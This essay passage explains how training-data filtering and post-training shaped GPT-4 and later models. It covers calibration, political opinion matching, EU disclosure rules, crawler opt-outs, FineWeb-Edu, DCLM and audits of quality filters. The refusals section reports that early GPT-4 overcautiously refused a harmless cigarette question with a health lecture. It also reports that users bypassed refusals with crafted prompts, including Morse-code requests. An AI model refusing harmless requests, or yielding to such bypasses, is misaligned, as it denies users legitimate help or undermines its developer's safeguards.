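OpenAI justifies its refusal by "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. The competitive reason is easy to understand, because a good data recipe is expensive to find and much cheaper to copy. The technical report says little about the safety reason, but in the system card OpenAI worries that a race between developers could lower safety standards. Forecasters it recruited expected a quieter launch to slow that race, and withholding the recipe fits the same reasoning. OpenAI also said it planned to show more details to outside parties, who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

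Schmidt (2023) criticized OpenAI in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, published the day GPT-4 was released. Schmidt argued that studies of training sets have consistently found that the data influences what a model writes, so anyone deciding where a model should not be used needs to know what is in its data. In Schmidt's reading, OpenAI was asking for trust and promising that fine-tuning would fix any remaining problems, but it had not earned that trust because it had used Reddit votes as its standard of quality. Schmidt also suspected a legal motive, since it is harder for people to sue over the use of their work when the dataset is hidden.

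Schmidt overstates in calling informed decisions impossible. Anyone with access to a model can test its output for bias, as researchers did with GPT-3.5. But they can't trace a bias to its cause, and they may not know what to test. If a filter has removed most pages in some dialect, only people who think to try that dialect will notice. OpenAI's safety argument has some force for the training method and the amount of computing power, but it is hard to see how knowing what share of web pages a hate-speech filter had removed would help a rival build a dangerous model sooner. The commercial argument does cover such details and was probably the main reason for withholding them, while the legal motive is only suspected.

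### How post-training changed GPT-4's answers

OpenAI shaped GPT-4's behaviour mainly after pretraining, with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human trainers ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model that predicts how much a typical rater would like an answer. Those predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

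This left the model unreliable on prompts for which the raters' instructions had been vague, and overcautious on harmless ones. OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward. A copy of GPT-4 classified each answer using a human-written rubric, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. The rubrics were detailed, and one option in a published example describes an apology that starts with "I", says it can't help, gives no reasons and never uses "we". To teach GPT-4 where the boundary lay, OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into nearly identical harmless ones, and trained GPT-4 not to refuse those.

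One effect of post-training was to make GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. Pretraining encourages this by pulling the model's probabilities towards the actual frequencies. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave to each option with how often such options were correct. The base model's calibration error was 0.007, a typical gap of less than one percentage point. Post-training raised the error about tenfold, to 0.074.

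OpenAI does not explain the loss, but the formula for post-training suggests a cause. Training on ratings multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(d/β), where d is the difference between their ratings and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the first is rated higher by 2β. The odds rise from 7:3 to about 17:1, which raises the first answer's probability to about 95%. If answers of this kind are still right only 70% of the time, the model is overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

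In this example the preferred answer stays the same, so a test that counts only correct choices would show no change. GPT-4's average score across the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams also barely changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% after post-training. Scores on individual exams changed more, with 13 rising and 15 falling. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Several exams are short, however, and the fall in microeconomics was four questions out of 30. OpenAI concludes that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. The test doesn't show whether this also holds for essays. OpenAI saw no fair way to compare the two models on them, because the base model is bad at following instructions.

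Post-training clearly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with false but statistically appealing answers, such as common sayings and misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model did much better. A base model tends to repeat errors that are popular in its training text. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the post-trained GPT-4 chose "yes" over the proverb. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from this test, so memorization could explain part of the gain.

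The best-known figures, which are about refusals, compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 rather than with GPT-4's base model. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Given openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, GPT-4 wrote toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Both models had been through post-training, and they also differed in size and data. OpenAI left GPT-4's base model out of its safety testing because the outside experts found it too difficult to use.

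The closest available comparison is between the early, instruction-following GPT-4 and the version OpenAI launched. The early version gave a general outline when asked how to make a bomb, while the launched version refused. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the early version refused and lectured the user on health, while the launched version suggested discount shops and duty-free sales. Post-training therefore made the model stricter on some requests and more permissive on others. It did not remove the model's ability to produce what it refused, since users could still get round the refusals with specially written prompts. In some cases, GPT-4 accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English.

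### Whose opinions the models gave

Unlike refusals and exam scores, answers to questions of opinion have no agreed standard of correctness, and post-training changed them in ways OpenAI had not asked for. The main evidence comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which gave language models the same questions that pollsters had put to the American public.

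The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. Pew's data includes each respondent's answers and background, so they could calculate the spread of opinion in the whole population and in 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and politics. They put each question to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each option's letter as the next token, rather than collecting written answers.

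To compare a model with a group, Santurkar and colleagues measured how far probability has to move along the scale of answers to turn one distribution into the other. This is the Wasserstein distance, W. For a question with N ordered answers the score is

1 − W / (N − 1),

averaged over all questions. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

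Each of the 60 groups resembled the population as a whole more closely than any model did. Most models matched the population only about as closely as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's later models came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The table gives the scores by political outlook for the GPT-3 base model (davinci) and three models with post-training, the last two from the GPT-3.5 family.

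| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The table shows that text-davinci-003 was a worse match than davinci for every group, including liberals, and an especially poor match for conservatives. The score fell by 0.053 for liberals and by 0.111 for the very conservative. The common summary that human feedback made the models more liberal leaves out the lower score for liberals.

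Much of the general fall has to do with the model concentrating its answers. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people disagree even within one party. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by reducing each group's distribution to its most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 closely matched the most common answers of liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden a 99% approval rating, which they describe as close to a caricature of the group. The same concentration of probability would account for GPT-4's loss of calibration.

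The scoring also favours models that choose answers at random. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across the four answers to an invented question. A model that gives each answer a 25% probability scores 0.83, close to the base models' scores. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, close to text-davinci-003's score. The smallest model in the study, with 350 million parameters, scored highest with every political group, though it is unlikely to have learned the most about American public opinion. A base model's good score is therefore weak evidence that its training text represented people fairly.

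The comparison is also weak because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were built on code-davinci-002, which Santurkar and colleagues did not test. Davinci had different training text, so some of the difference may come from pretraining. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is a better guide, since the second is an improved version of the first. Between those two models, the score for very conservative people fell by 0.073 and the score for liberals by 0.046. Sharper answers also widen any existing gap between groups, so some of the change may not be a change in political direction.

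The raters are an obvious possible cause. OpenAI had reported that the people who rated answers for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but do not claim to have found the cause, because OpenAI's later raters and data are not public. All nine models, including the base models, represented some groups poorly, among them people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers. Raters cannot explain this for the base models, but these groups may write less of the text on the web.

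When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, most models moved somewhat towards that group's opinions, but they still matched some groups better than others. These results cover only American opinion and multiple-choice questions, and a model may express itself differently in conversation. Outsiders can no longer rerun the study because OpenAI withdrew davinci and the three later models in January 2024, as it had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability*. It has since shut down the base models that replaced them, according to OpenAI's *All models*.

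### Why developers steer

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) says that its reviewers should not favour any political group, and calls any bias that emerges anyway a bug. Its guidance to reviewers ranged from specific instructions, such as not to complete requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as to avoid taking positions on controversial topics. OpenAI wrote the post after users shared ChatGPT outputs that they considered politically biased or offensive, and it conceded that many of the complaints were valid.

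A simpler motive is usefulness. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot that answers a question with more questions, and even experts paid to probe GPT-4 could do little with the base model. Usage policy and legal risk are also motives. OpenAI's trainers rewarded the model for refusing requests for output that company policies forbid, and for answering carefully in regulated fields like medicine and law. OpenAI distinguishes between removing text that the user did not want, which serves the user, and removing text that the provider does not want to supply. It admits that the second is harder to justify, since the provider may be blocking harmless uses that it cannot tell from harmful ones.

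A developer could in principle act on these motives by filtering the training text, but most of them need more precision than a filter has. OpenAI gives the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable in a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. A filter can only assess the document, not how the model will later be used. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives this as the reason most of the company's effective safety measures come after pretraining.

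Even so, OpenAI began filtering out more kinds of data. For GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, it removed data that could contribute to hateful or violent content, child sexual abuse material, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, last updated in April 2025, also lists spam and sites that collect personal information among the material OpenAI filters out. According to its *Privacy designed with intelligence*, OpenAI handles personal data by first excluding known bad sources, then removing duplicates, partly so that the model is less likely to learn facts about private individuals, and then applying a second filter that its privacy engineers built.

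### GPT-6 Astra and the European rule

Since August 2025, EU law has required more disclosure than OpenAI offered for GPT-4. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content, using an official template. The European Commission intends the summaries to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. For models released before the rule took effect, companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, and may leave gaps if they justify them. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

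OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 2 September 2026, the day before the model's European release. The model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text, as well as images, audio and video. OpenAI lists these sources:

- Common Crawl and other public datasets
- pages that OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, collected
- material from partners, some of it not public
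- conversations of people who use ChatGPT and similar products, subject to their privacy settings
- synthetic data, which OpenAI generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and more specialised models
- work that OpenAI and its contractors commissioned, some of it from experienced professionals.

This is far more than OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, but it includes little about how the text was selected. OpenAI describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" but doesn't define quality or give thresholds, removal rates or mixture weights. It names the tools it uses against illegal content, which include keyword rules, classifiers and matching against digital fingerprints of known files, but doesn't say how much they removed. Readers can't work out the chance that a page with a given score would survive filtering for GPT-6 Astra, as they could for GPT-3 from its report.

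This is partly due to the rule itself. Its template calls for broad ranges of size, and its section on data processing covers copyright and illegal content, not quality filters. The Commission says it weighed transparency against the protection of trade secrets. But the Commission also expects a list of the top 10% of all domains that a company has scraped, and OpenAI lists no domains, only categories such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

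### Website opt-outs

Publishers now filter the training text too. A website can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. The file has no legal force of its own, but the major search engines obey it, and OpenAI has designed GPTBot to do the same. When OpenAI has a site's GPTBot instructions, it also takes steps to apply them to public datasets, which matters if a publisher has blocked GPTBot but forgotten Common Crawl. Such a publisher sets the keep rate k to 0 for its own pages, whatever their quality.

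In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced how quickly this blocking spread across 14,000 web domains behind three public training sets, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt from 2016 to April 2024. The turning point came in mid-2023, just after OpenAI introduced GPTBot. In April 2023, sites that completely barred at least one AI-related crawler held less than 3% of the text from the largest domains. A year later they held 20% to 33%. Across the full training sets the share was only 5% to 7%, because small sites seldom barred crawlers. In one of the three sets, sites with 25.9% of the text from the largest domains barred OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta.

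News sites restricted the largest share of their text, nearly 45%. A crawler that obeys these restrictions therefore collects a different mixture. If news makes up 20% of a collection, and news sites withhold 45% of their text while other sites withhold 20%, the share of news drops to about 15%. Longpre and colleagues expect the mixture to shift away from news, forums and social media, and towards the websites of shops and organisations. Many more publishers object than robots.txt shows. Terms of service restrict the use of around half of the text in the three sets, but most crawlers ignore these terms.

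This filter had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because their training text predates GPTBot. A recent model may be trained on less current journalism than they were, unless its developer pays for it. Partnerships with publishers can supply that journalism, but the choice of newspapers then depends on commercial contracts.

### How far "a view of the internet" still fits

In 2023 OpenAI described its pretraining data as "a big dataset that contains parts of the Internet". To outsiders, "a filtered view of the internet" seems a fair description of the GPT-4 base model, though its training data is also known to have included licensed text and some mathematics exercises. The phrase fits what the GPT-4 that people used knew better than how it behaved. Post-training barely changed the model's exam results, but it altered its confidence, its tendency to repeat popular errors and the requests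 it would accept. Studying the web would therefore have helped someone predict the facts in its answers, but they would have needed OpenAI's rubrics to predict its refusals.

The phrase "filtered view of the internet" fits GPT-6 Astra less well, because its training data includes private conversations and commissioned professional work that were never on the web. It also includes synthetic data, which derives from the web only indirectly. The models that wrote this data had been through post-training, so their text carries the influence of earlier rubrics and raters' preferences into the next model's training data. The web may still supply most of the words, but a list of sources without mixture weights doesn't show whether it does.

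## FineWeb-Edu and DCLM: selecting pages that teach or explain

OpenAI filters its recent training data "for quality" without defining the word. Open datasets offer more useful definitions, and their makers publish the text, the filters and the experiments behind them. GPT-3's classifier favoured pages like those Reddit users linked to. In 2024 two open datasets set more specific standards. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that would be useful in a school, and DCLM keeps pages that read like good answers to questions. Newer datasets have overtaken FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, but developers still use the methods of both.

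### FineWeb-Edu: grades from a language model

In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the company Hugging Face first built a general collection, FineWeb, from 96 Common Crawl archives. They chose its filters mainly by training two models of 1.71 billion parameters on each version of the data and comparing the versions' average scores on eight tests of knowledge and common sense.

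Unexpectedly, the models hardly improved when the FineWeb team removed every page that also occurred in a newer archive. In an archive from late 2013, the 10% of text that remained was worse training material than the 90% removed, and it contained more advertising and lists of meaningless keywords. A plausible reason is that good pages stay online from one crawl to the next while much spam appears only once. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each archive. After further filtering based on punctuation and repeated lines, FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens.

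To make FineWeb-Edu, the researchers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, grade 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to add up points criterion by criterion and to keep grade-school and middle-school pupils in mind, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

Running such a large model over all of FineWeb would have been very expensive, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict its grades. They used an existing embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers representing its content, then fitted a linear regression on 410,000 graded pages to predict the grade from those numbers. On the other 50,000 graded pages, the classifier identified those graded 3 or higher with an F1 score of 82%, a measure that accounts for both missed pages and false alarms.

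Keeping only pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, about 9% of the original. The threshold was a compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens scored 37% on MMLU when the text came from FineWeb-Edu and 33% when it came from FineWeb. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance grew by half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

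### DCLM: pages that resemble good answers

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a contest in which everyone trains models the same way and only the data differ. The raw material is 240 trillion tokens, all of Common Crawl before 2023. Their own entry, DCLM-Baseline, is the dataset usually called DCLM.

Li and colleagues first removed spam, repetitive pages and non-English text, using the rules of an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb. Then they trained a fastText classifier, a simple and very fast program that scores a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. The training set had about 400,000 documents, half ordinary web pages and half "good" examples. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts in the Reddit forum ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"). The researchers kept the 10% of documents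 with the highest scores, which left 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the raw crawl.

They also trained the classifier on other good examples, including an approximation of GPT-3's mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens. The core score is an average over 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect performance.

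| Good examples | Documents kept | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Approximation of GPT-3's mixture | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The new examples beat GPT-3's by 3.5 points on the core score. The published RefinedWeb dataset, which was built without such a classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so GPT-3's choice of examples seems to have added very little. Small gaps in the table may be noise, because Li and colleagues could not repeat many runs. The comparison covers only the choice of examples, since they used a fixed cut-off in place of GPT-3's random draw.

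DCLM also did better than FineWeb-Edu on MMLU, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 billion tokens scored 51% with DCLM and 37% with FineWeb-Edu. A longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens, with code and mathematics added, reached 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much computation. OpenAI had given Wikipedia and books extra weight in GPT-3's training, but when Li and colleagues replaced a third of a smaller model's DCLM data with such sources, its core score fell from 31.1 to 29.9.

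Chat models influenced the standard of quality in both datasets. A chat model graded pages for FineWeb-Edu, and DCLM's good examples included answers written by chat models. A company's raters can therefore affect, through their preferences during post-training, which human-written pages a later model learns from.

The labels "educational" and "good answer" shouldn't be taken too literally, however. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that such classifiers raise test scores in large part by discarding pages typical of low-quality text, and not by selecting pages closer to the good examples. In some cases the selected pages were even better training text than the good examples.

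### Which scores rise

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with and without filtering by DCLM's classifier. Filtering raised the average score over ten tests from 63.3 to 64.8. Almost all of this gain came from exam-style questions about school and university subjects. MMLU scores rose by 8.5 points, and scores on the two halves of ARC rose by 3.6 and 3.0. Scores on the other seven tests, on subjects such as trivia and common sense, changed by between −1.2 and +1.4 points, and these changes nearly cancelled out.

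The effect of a filter can also reverse as models grow. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the FineWeb-Edu models scored 5.0 points higher at 240 million parameters but 4.4 points lower at one billion. Their science scores were higher at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

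### What models write when nobody sets a topic

Test scores reveal little about what a model writes when it isn't given a task. Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied such text in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. They trained a classifier to tell whether a passage came from RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, and it was right 89.8% of the time. They then took three base models, each trained wholly or mainly on one of these datasets, and had each generate 8,192 passages from a single starting token. The classifier, trained only on the original web text, traced 89.2% of the generated passages to the right dataset.

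The choice of filter therefore leaves a recognisable mark on the output. Part of that mark is layout. DCLM's text, for example, has many blank lines between sentences because of the program that extracted it. When Mansour and Heckel removed the layout from two other web datasets, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 87% to 72%. The mark also includes subject matter, and they found that FineWeb-Edu consists mostly of educational and scientific text.

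Text that a model generates without a prompt also reflects the proportions of different sources in its training data. Mansour and Heckel generated such text from two models whose mixtures of web pages, books, code and other sources were public. They used a classifier to sort the passages by source, and the proportions roughly matched the training mixtures, although the classifier confused two overlapping web collections. A model can match these proportions without copying its training text. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) found that unprompted text generally became less similar to the training data as the compared passages got longer.

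For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models, prompting them with neutral openings such as "Actually," and no chat formatting. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote fiction and other literary text most often (9.1%). Religious text made up 4.6% of the DeepSeek models' output and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's, while Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Mathematics and programming were among the top five subjects in every family.

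Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions come from its training data. This is likely but hard to confirm, because the models had all been through post-training and their developers have not published the full data mixtures. A model may also know a subject well even if it rarely brings it up. GPT-OSS, for example, wrote about law in less than 0.2% of cases, yet it does not do noticeably worse than the others on legal tests. Filtering most easily changes a model's default subject and manner, and a specific prompt can override both.

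### Lost topics, styles and languages

Penedo and colleagues found that the educational filter increased the share of FineWeb about education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. They also found that the model trained on the filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, was better at predicting Wikipedia, research papers and program code, while the model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting general web pages, Reddit and tweets in African American English.

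Strict selection does not always have this effect. Mansour and Heckel trained small models on seven datasets and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on Paloma, a collection that includes Reddit, Twitter, code and academic writing. The model trained on FineWeb scored 54.3, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu 66.3, and the one trained on DCLM 42.2. DCLM's score was the best for any single dataset, even though its filter is very strict. The filter's examples of good text include Reddit posts, which may have helped, and the layout of DCLM's text may have helped too. An equal mixture of all seven datasets did slightly better, at 41.2.

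*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score from an educational classifier enough for the filter to keep it. Over billions of pages, such a filter would favour one impersonal style over others that convey the same facts.

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are English datasets, so other languages are almost entirely missing. Applying their methods to another language can also produce a different mix of topics. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) applied an educational filter to Romanian web text. Before filtering, this text contained much less science and technology than English web text, but a similar share of food and dining. Filtering raised the food and dining share in Romanian and lowered it in English.

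Smaller languages also run out of text sooner. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the researchers trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens, normally using each token at most twice. For Arabic, keeping the best 10% left so little text that they had to copy it ten times.

### The case for choosing data by test results

Supporters of benchmark-driven selection reply that every filter has a target, stated or not. Li and colleagues chose their examples of good text by trying candidates and comparing test scores. The Apple researchers argue that "quality" means little without a task, since nobody can rank a proof, a poem and a news report on one scale. They therefore made their target explicit by scoring web pages on their similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests and keeping the top 10%. Models trained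 on those pages matched models trained on pages chosen by the best existing filters, with 35% to 55% as much computing power.

In the same study, the model trained for the ten tests scored 66.5 on them, against 64.8 for DCLM, but fell behind on 39 other tests, with 44.2 against 46.3. When the researchers targeted those 39 tests instead, the model scored 46.4 on them and 65.0 on the original ten, slightly ahead of DCLM on both. Selecting for a broad set of tests therefore largely avoids the loss of general ability, and the objection that benchmark-driven selection narrows a model's knowledge applies most to filters tuned to a few tests.

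The objection about voice is harder to answer, because none of these tests shows whether a model has learned from many kinds of writer or from one. But in the Apple study, DCLM and the selection for 39 tests agreed on only 32% of their documents and produced nearly equal scores. This suggests that a developer could choose a set of pages with more dialects, genres and points of view without lowering test scores much.

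Some developers already avoid relying on a single standard. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained first on broad text and then on increasingly educational text, ending with the top 35%. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a mixture of educational pages and DCLM had the best average score on general tasks, though each result comes from a single training run.

### How much a strict filter wastes

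How strictly to filter text depends on the size of the model. In the Apple study, small training runs did best with the top 3% of the text, but the researchers expect runs a thousand times larger to do best with about 30%. Larger models benefit from more varied text, and the study found this pattern even when models trained on their text only once.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) went further by also training models on unfiltered text. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. RefinedWeb's rules kept 13% of the sample and DCLM's full procedure kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on the raw sample and each filtered version until further training stopped helping or they reached their compute limit. Small models did worst on the raw sample. Models with 330 million parameters or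 more eventually predicted text, including educational text, better when trained on the raw sample than on any filtered version.

This experiment puts strict filters at a disadvantage, because 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only 14 million, far too few for a large model. The comparison with RefinedWeb is fairer. A billion-parameter model trained on the raw crawl overtook one trained on RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, and after about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating to the whole crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter would become the better choice at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain worthwhile until training runs reach that size.

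Their result makes sense because a model large enough to recognise spam from its opening can learn how spam continues without changing how it continues an encyclopedia article. This doesn't apply at the start of a document, where there is no text yet to recognise. When Mohri and colleagues added pages with their words in random order, a large model improved on average but got worse at predicting the first token. Junk that doesn't harm answers to prompts could therefore still show up in text generated without a prompt.

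### Rewriting pages, and the successors

Developers can also rewrite a poor page instead of discarding it. Nguyen (2026), in *Data as Foundation*, argues that increasingly strict filters overfit to existing tests and discard useful material. Having a language model rewrite discarded documents roughly doubled the amount of useful training text. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, one of the main successors to DCLM, combines selection with rewriting. According to the Apple study, Nvidia had a model rephrase the lowest-quality pages once and the highest-quality pages in five different styles. Of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion are synthetic. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% on MMLU using Nemotron-CC's high-quality part and 63.1% using DCLM, although the researchers had not removed test questions from Nemotron-CC.

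*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports further gains. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its data averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, 2.6 points more than one trained on Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text and 7.1 points more than one trained on lightly filtered web pages. Rewriting good pages worked better than rewriting bad ones, so recycling rejected pages makes most sense once the good ones run short. Using a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages worked nearly as well as using an 8-billion-parameter one. Text in a single style helped early in training but helped less later, while text in varied styles kept helping.

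FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are no longer the best open datasets, but later work still draws on them. *Edu-QuRating* beat FineWeb-Edu in September 2026 with a newer educational filter, and FineWeb2 and its filtered version, FineWeb2-HQ, extend the approach to many languages. *MiniCPM4* (2025) trained its classifier on highly graded pages together with DCLM's two kinds of good examples. *EngGPT2* (2026) still used FineWeb-Edu, with pages from crawls up to 2025.

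Rewriting is now common in the largest models too. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among those whose developers report using or benefiting from it. Rewriting can keep facts and subjects that a filter would have removed, but it replaces the author's wording with the rewriting model's. For example, a gardener's rambling forum post may enter the training set as a tidy list of questions and answers that gives the same advice in the model's words.

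## School newspapers and banned words: whose writing the filters remove

Developers mostly judge a filter by the test scores of the models they train on its output, but those scores don't show whose writing the filter removed. Some researchers have therefore audited filters directly. They run a filter on text whose authors or subjects they know something about, then compare the results across groups.

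### Student journalism and GPT-3's filter

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied US high-school newspapers in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* because they needed one kind of text from people in very different circumstances. They collected 910,000 articles from 2010 to 2019, written at 1,410 schools. They rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description, using open substitutes for the books and Reddit-linked pages the original was trained on, and used it to score every article. On text it had not been trained on, the rebuilt classifier correctly distinguished reference text from ordinary crawled pages 92% of the time.

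An article about Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. A chatty profile of a graduating pupil who recalled a silly English class and recommended lots of coffee scored 0.001. GPT-3's filtering rule would have had a 91% chance of keeping the first and a 0.2% chance of keeping the second.

To separate subject from style, the researchers fitted a regression to 10,000 opinion pieces. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

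A second regression compared the average scores of 968 schools with census and school data. The average was about 1 point higher for each of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of pupils.

Each effect is small, but they add up. The regression predicts an average score of roughly 0.22 for a school of 250 pupils in an entirely rural county where 15% of local adults have a degree and the median home costs $100,000. For a school of 1,000 pupils in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have a degree and the median home costs $800,000, it predicts roughly 0.36. Under GPT-3's rule, an article scoring 0.36 is about twice as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.22.

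All these factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Home values, the measure of wealth, stopped being significant when Gururangan and colleagues added either the racial make-up of the school or the local Republican vote, and adding the vote also removed the effect of rural location. Education and school size remained significant in both cases. The regression doesn't control for topic, so part of the gap may come from schools in different places writing about different things. The sample also leaves out schools that had no newspaper website or didn't use one particular website template.

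The researchers also compared the classifier's scores with three human standards. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference. One article that treated the pandemic as a government psychological operation scored 0.98. In 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the classifier's scores were only weakly correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12) but varied widely with the essay question, averaging 0.74 for essays on whether advertisements exaggerate and 0.05 for essays on whether group travel is best. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower than amateur fan fiction.

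These scores measure how closely a text resembles the reference collections, and Gururangan and colleagues object to calling that resemblance "quality". Sociolinguists use the term "language ideology" for the often unspoken beliefs that make one way of using language seem better or more correct than others. Gururangan and colleagues argue that training a filter on examples of good text builds in such a belief, because somebody has to choose the examples, and a narrow part of society wrote or selected them. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In the open imitation of GPT-2's training data, which came from pages linked on Reddit, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and British and American news outlets are the most common. The school newspapers support this argument more strongly for subject and style than for social class.

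### Game developers and home inspectors

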